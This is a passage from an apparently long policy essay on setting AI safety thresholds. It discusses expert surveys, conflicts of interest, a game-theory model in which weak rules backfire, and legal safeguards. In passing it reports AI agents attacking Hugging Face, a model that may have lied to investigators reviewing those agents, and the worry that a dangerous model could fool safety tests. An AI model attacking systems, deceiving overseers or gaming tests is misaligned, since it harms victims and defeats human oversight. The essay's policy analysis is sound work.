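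In California, outside experts have advised on how to carry out SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi and others published in November 2026 covers choices such as which companies the rules should apply to and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. It had a lead writer, a writing group of 12 and an advisory group of five. According to its notes, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California Office of Emergency Services.

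### What the experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence of what experts think about AI thresholds. In September and October 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD invited 379 people to take the survey. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some.

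| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
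| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rejected no statement more firmly than the last one, yet SB 53 took that approach a year later.

They agreed much less about where a threshold should come from. Most thought that limits on what a model can do should follow from threat models, or accounts of how a model might lead to harm (1.05). But they agreed that experts have not settled on threat models for many risks (1.06). For limits on the risk itself, they gave lukewarm support of about 0.6 to each of expert opinion, limits in other industries and cost-benefit analysis. Their average response was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable.

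Experts in the private sector tended to disagree that training compute should identify models for closer scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while the others tended to agree (0.79). They also showed less support for telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). This fits the idea that people favour rules that suit their employers, but the evidence is thin. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report could have come from just 12 respondents, and with 98 statements, about five differences would pass the usual statistical test by chance.

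Schuett and colleagues acknowledge another bias in the survey. Respondents weren't asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were. Respondents also weren't asked for any particular value, so the survey can support an argument about who should set a pass mark, but it gives a regulator no figure to adopt.

### Experts who depend on developers

Adams could study ozone without a power company's permission, because anyone can make the gas and measure its effects. But outsiders need the developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model, and many of the people who understand these systems best work for a developer or might want to.

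The inquiry into OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face shows how far this dependence can go. According to TNW, OpenAI gave investigators the computing credits, worth about $400,000, that they needed to read the records of some 1,200 agents. They read the records with an OpenAI model, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They were open about the problem, and none of this proves that their findings were wrong. But an adviser who will need the same company's help again has a reason to word criticism gently.

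A panel that excluded everyone with ties to a developer would know less about how models fail and which tests they can easily pass. Zieky and Perie discuss a milder version of this problem in schools. Judges of real candidates must know what the candidates can do and what level the test should require. If nobody knows both, Zieky and Perie suggest choosing people who know one and giving them information about the other. They also warn that judges should have no personal reason to be strict or lenient. For example, teachers may go easy on their own pupils if they think the results will be used to judge their teaching.

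An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way. Developers' staff would explain what a model can do and answer questions under a legal duty to be truthful. A panel of hospital security managers, police investigators and independent researchers would then decide how much help to an intruder is too much. Developers could still mislead the panel by leaving things out, so the panel would need its own access to the model and public money for computing.

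### Disclosure, balance and the duty to explain

Advisers can disclose their interests in a short note, as in the Carnegie report. Disclosure lets readers treat advice with caution, but it doesn't tell them how much to discount it. It also comes too late if an adviser joins a developer after the advice is published. If nearly every qualified person has some tie to a developer, a regulator may learn little from a list of those ties.

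Balanced membership affects a panel's advice, but the effect depends on how the panel combines its members' views. Suppose five judges propose pass marks of 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76, which average 72. If a judge who wants an easy test replaces the first and proposes 40, the average drops to 66.4, but the median, or middle value, stays at 72. The median gives no protection once most judges want an easy test. Bargaining gives no protection either, and it left Europe's road test for diesel cars with a weaker limit than the Commission had proposed.

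Rules on nationality, like those for the EU's scientific panel, don't balance commercial interests. A panel could meet them with 60 people who all hoped to work for the same developer. The requirement that members be independent of providers matters more, but its value will depend on whether the Commission also considers research grants, free computing and future jobs.

Publishing the advice lets outsiders see when a regulator departs from it. Lazarus could compare the ozone limit with the committee's range because both were public. For an AI test, the regulator should publish each judge's estimate as well as the average, since a wide spread gives officials more room to choose. The panel should also separate its findings from its preferences. For example, it could report that models scoring below 950 helped novices break into its test network, and then state separately that it recommends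 a pass mark of 970, which also depends on a judgment about safety margins. The ozone committee mixed the two, which made its advice easier to override.

The EPA had to explain why it departed from expert advice, but it still chose a weaker limit, and the court case ended more than five years after the decision. A similar delay would outlast several generations of AI models. But the duty to explain forced the agency to show which evidence it doubted, and it exposed the poor reasoning behind the limit for plants. A law could require an AI regulator to publish its reasons within weeks, before a new pass mark takes effect. The EU could also require the Commission to explain any decision not to act on an alert from the scientific panel.

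A duty to explain departures from expert advice works only if the advisers recommend a stricter threshold than the regulator wants. If they come from the industry or fear losing access to its models, they may recommend an easy threshold themselves, and a regulator that follows their advice will have no departure to explain.

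## Whether an easy threshold is better than none

When a regulator and its advisers both settle for an easy threshold, a legislature may have to choose between that threshold and none. The usual argument for accepting it is that a weak rule gives the regulator staff, data and legal authority, that it keeps the worst products off the market, and that lawmakers can tighten it later. The last point matters most, because the other benefits are modest unless a stricter rule follows.

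### What a weak first rule can achieve

A regulator cannot enforce a strict rule if it doesn't know who is building advanced models or how to test them. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and supports weaker rules mainly as preparation. A ban would require governments to monitor AI developers or their hardware. Test results collected under a weak rule could also help lawmakers write a later one that forces developers to shut down dangerous models. Bank supervisors similarly needed decades of reporting before they could measure how closely the largest banks were connected, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI.

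But a regulator learns only what the rule requires developers to report. It learns almost nothing if Larch's developer sends a certificate, but it can see which requests got help if the developer has to send all 1,000 answers. Neither duty needs a pass mark, and most of the weak rules that Dickens discusses, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, don't have one. The first premise is therefore a better argument for making developers report than for giving them an easy test.

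Whether the second premise holds depends on which products fail. The easy test in the earlier example blocked 20 of 200 unsafe models. If those 20 would have caused half the harm, the test was worth having. But a refusal test like Larch's measures whether a model will help intruders, not how useful that help would be. It would fail a weak model that refuses nothing and pass a highly capable one that refuses only crude requests. Dickens gives mandatory testing only a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time, because he expects a model capable of killing everyone to be capable of fooling the test. That objection doesn't apply to more common harms such as fraud, where even an easy test can catch a careless developer.

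### Whether weak rules become stricter

Dickens looked for research on whether weak rules lead to strong ones and found it inconclusive. He could think of some weak rules that came before stronger ones and others that didn't. Even when a stronger rule followed, a change in public attitudes may have produced both. The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier studies) of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The evidence was mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. Even clear evidence would be a weak guide to regulation, because passing a law is very different from answering a request.

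The European road test and the Chinese standard suggest that tightening is more likely when officials have a measurement they find hard to ignore and a date on which they must look at it. Europe's allowance for diesel cars shrank after the rule tied part of it to instrument error and required a yearly review, while China's committee kept its 90% pass mark as models improved. But governments can reverse a tightening. Mehta gives the example of the American council that decides which financial firms could endanger the whole system. It tightened its framework in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change.

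Whether developers support raising a pass mark depends on how far their models already exceed it. Suppose the mark is 900, Larch scores 960 and its rivals score about 905. Larch's developer would gain from a mark of 950, which would take its rivals off the market. If every model scored about 905, no developer would gain and all would have reason to oppose the change. A weak rule makes the second situation more likely, because developers get no further legal benefit from improving once they reach 900. By then, they will also have built their testing and contracts around the existing mark, so they can truthfully tell lawmakers that changing it would be expensive.

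Developers can also argue that the science is not ready. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), a paper on how companies use "AI safety" to resist oversight, opens with Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, in which Dario Amodei pointed to the "nascency" of the science. That may well have been fair, but developers can use it to justify an easy threshold for as long as nobody funds better science.

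The newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills. The newsletter argues that the largest companies mostly wrote the regulatory response to that summer's incidents, and that they can absorb the cost of auditors and compliance teams. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell why it changed its position. A company can also support mandatory audits while opposing a higher pass mark.

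### How an easy threshold can do harm

A pass can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the earlier example, 20% of all models were unsafe, compared with 18.5% of those that passed the easy test. Suppose hospitals replace untested models with certified ones. If the certificates lead them to use AI over 8% more (20 ÷ 18.5 = 1.08), they will use unsafe models more often than they did without any test. With the strict test, which left 2.7% of passing models unsafe, they would have to use AI more than seven times as much for that to happen. Mehta acknowledges a similar danger in his own proposal, which might copy the apparent rigour of bank rules without the conditions that make them work.

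A certificate may also protect a developer in court. Suppose criminals use Larch to attack a hospital, which loses $10 million and has a 60% chance of recovering it from the developer. If a certificate cuts that chance to 30%, the developer's expected liability falls from $6 million to $3 million, so it has less reason to spend money preventing attacks. A full defence, like the one in the first draft of California's SB 813, could reduce that liability to zero.

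Weak rules can also displace stricter ones. Dickens describes "regulation fatigue", in which lawmakers ask why they need more rules when they already have some. He doesn't think supporting SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act crowded out a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. But a weak rule can also replace a stronger one within the same bill, as happened when the RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

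A weak national rule would be especially hard to correct if it also stopped states from going further. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on how developers design and train models, so that companies don't face different rules in different states. This would make compliance cheaper, but if Congress also set an easy threshold, states such as California could not set a stricter one. Rubenstein (2026) argues instead in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts.

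Finally, developers learn from a threshold how little they have to do. A developer that would have aimed for 970 refusals to protect its reputation may stop at 900 once officials have declared that sufficient. Dickens sees a similar risk in laws that make companies follow their own safety frameworks, because companies may respond by publishing weak ones.

### Why a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to show how a minimum standard can make a product less safe. Their model has two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. They act in this order:

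1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the specialist's finished product, the generalist's model, or both.
2. The generalist decides how much to invest in safety and performance.
3. The specialist decides how much to add.
4. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety. Let g be the safety of the generalist's model and s the safety of the finished product. If the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

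generalist's profit = s/2 − g²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − g)²

The squares make each further improvement cost more than the last. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 it already reaches. The generalist can then invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must provide the full 0.49 or lose the sale. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the generalist earns more than before. The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to several possible rules, with revenue shared equally.

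| Minimum required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Product 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

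In this example, a very weak minimum for the specialist has no effect. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 does harm, because it is just below what the companies would have achieved on their own. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the generalist pushes so much of the cost onto the specialist that the specialist earns nothing.

The last row shows that when both companies are regulated, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. They couldn't get this result by simply promising it to each other. If the generalist voluntarily invested 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25, because that would earn it 0.31 instead of 0.25. The generalist would earn 0.125, less than it does now, so it wouldn't invest 0.5. A rule that binds both companies lets each rely on the other's contribution.

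In the fuller version, the companies also invest in performance. A rule for both companies can then improve performance if safety work makes performance work cheaper, as cleaner training data might. Performance stays the same if the two costs are independent, and may fall if safety work makes performance work more expensive.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies in a game of this type would otherwise invest in both safety and performance, some weak rule for the specialist backfires. They also simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares. Some rules still backfired when the companies chose the revenue split that was jointly best for them, under three definitions of "best".

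### What the result depends on

The model assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra, the companies would not invest in safety without a rule, so a rule could not make things worse. Hospitals may well pay more for accurate summaries of doctors' notes. But when criminals use Larch to attack a network, the victims are not its customers, so its customers may pay little extra for safety work that would protect those victims. The risk that an easy threshold backfires is therefore a greater concern where a product's buyers would suffer from its faults.

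It also assumes that the specialist can make up for what the generalist leaves out. Benjamin Laufer himself casts doubt on this in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, writing that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the general model. If the specialist could not reach the minimum alone, the generalist would have to keep investing or lose the sale. Adapting a model can also make it less safe, which the formulas don't allow for.

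The model also assumes that the regulator measures safety correctly and can enforce the minimum. If the test is easy, the generalist could cut its investment while the specialist does only enough to pass, and the finished product might fall below the official minimum. The model may therefore understate the harm from a badly designed test.

Competition could also change the result. The main analysis has one generalist and one specialist, but real specialists can choose among several general models. A generalist that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival. Laufer and colleagues leave this for future research.

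Laufer warns that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law, but its results suggest which laws might backfire. In the model, rules that apply only to the generalist don't backfire, which is reassuring about laws like SB 53 that cover only the developers of large models. The European Union regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk applications, but its rules could still backfire if the burden falls mainly on the companies that build the applications. As the delayed high-risk rules approach, the AI Office could check whether model developers are cutting back their own safety work.

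### Safeguards that a law could include

An easy threshold is probably worse than none if it shields developers from lawsuits and overrides stricter laws passed by other lawmakers. It is probably better than none if it does neither and developers have to hand over their full test results. Even then, it can stay easy for decades, so a legislature may want to limit the regulator's freedom to leave it unchanged. Mehta proposes several safeguards borrowed from banking but does not test them.

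An independent check, like the one NAEP provides for American schools, would show whether the models that pass are safe. A separate body could retest a random sample of them with much stronger elicitation. In the earlier example, a sample of 20 passing models would include an average of three or four unsafe ones under the easy test and about 0.5 under the strict test, so even a small sample could reveal that a test is very easy. But a regulator could dismiss the results as not comparable with its own, or ministers could cut the other body's budget. The retests would also need skilled people, computing power and a legal right of access to the models.

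If the law requires the regulator to publish raw scores, readers can see Larch's score fall from 960 to 910 even though it passes both times. Mehta would also publish a developer's own measurements beside standardised ones, to guard against methods that make results look better than they should. Banking rules go further and limit how much a bank can gain from such methods. If the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives €60 billion, the latest international rules require it to use at least €72.5 billion. An AI regulator could treat failure rates the same way. If a developer reported a 1% failure rate and the standard test found 8%, the regulator would use at least 5.8%.

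A regulator could get round this by making the standard test easy or by publishing only averages that hide a model's worst results. Detailed scores also show criminals which models to try, so the regulator could delay publishing the most sensitive scores or give them only to vetted researchers. Publishing scores still reveals less than publishing the test itself, as the Federal Reserve has chosen to do with its models for banks.

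Automatic review dates would force officials to look at this evidence. Mehta suggests a review at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. But a reluctant regulator could conclude every year that nothing needs to change, or examine only the cost of compliance. The law should therefore require officials to compare the threshold with the outside yardstick at each review. Reviews take staff time and give developers a regular chance to ask for a lower threshold.

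Legislatures should distinguish a review date from a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. The International Center for Law & Economics wants both, so that rules adapt as technology changes. Mehta also supports sunset clauses, partly to stop a future government from keeping and misusing inherited powers. But if lawmakers are too busy or divided to act, an easy threshold with only a review date stays in force, while one with a sunset clause expires with nothing to replace it.

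A stronger option is a threshold that tightens unless the regulator publishes a good reason to stop it. For example, a law could halve the number of failures allowed on Larch's test each year, from 100 to 50, 25 and then 12. The regulator could offset this by making the questions easier, so the law would have to keep their difficulty constant or require an outside check on it. The limit could also become too strict for a test of this length to apply reliably. By the third year, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would meet the standard but still exceed 12 failures about one time in five.

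Mehta would have regulators tighten or relax requirements based on a public index of how fast AI capabilities are growing. They could depart from the index if they explained why. He thinks rules that relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government. The index would still leave much to the regulator's judgement, and developers might hide their progress or hurry to release models before requirements tightened.

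If ministers judge a regulator by how many models pass, a separate body could set the threshold so that the regulator isn't tempted to lower it. This would help little if the same minister appointed both bodies and controlled their budgets. Officials could also pressure the separate body informally. A truly independent body might set the threshold too high, because it would not have to answer for useful models kept off the market. It should therefore have to publish the expected drawbacks of each threshold it considers.

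Outsiders also need a way to challenge a threshold. Paris, Brussels and Madrid turned out not to have one for Europe's road test. A law could let hospitals, local governments and researchers submit evidence that passing models are unsafe, require the regulator to reply within 60 days, and allow an appeal to a court. The regulator could still keep the evidence secret or rely on judges to defer to its technical judgement. Even if it lost, it could adopt the same threshold again with better reasons. Developers would probably demand the same right and use it against strict thresholds, as industry groups did with the American ozone limit. The law could keep the existing threshold in force until the court decides, so that long cases don't weaken the rule, and let the regulator suspend individual models that outside tests have found dangerous.
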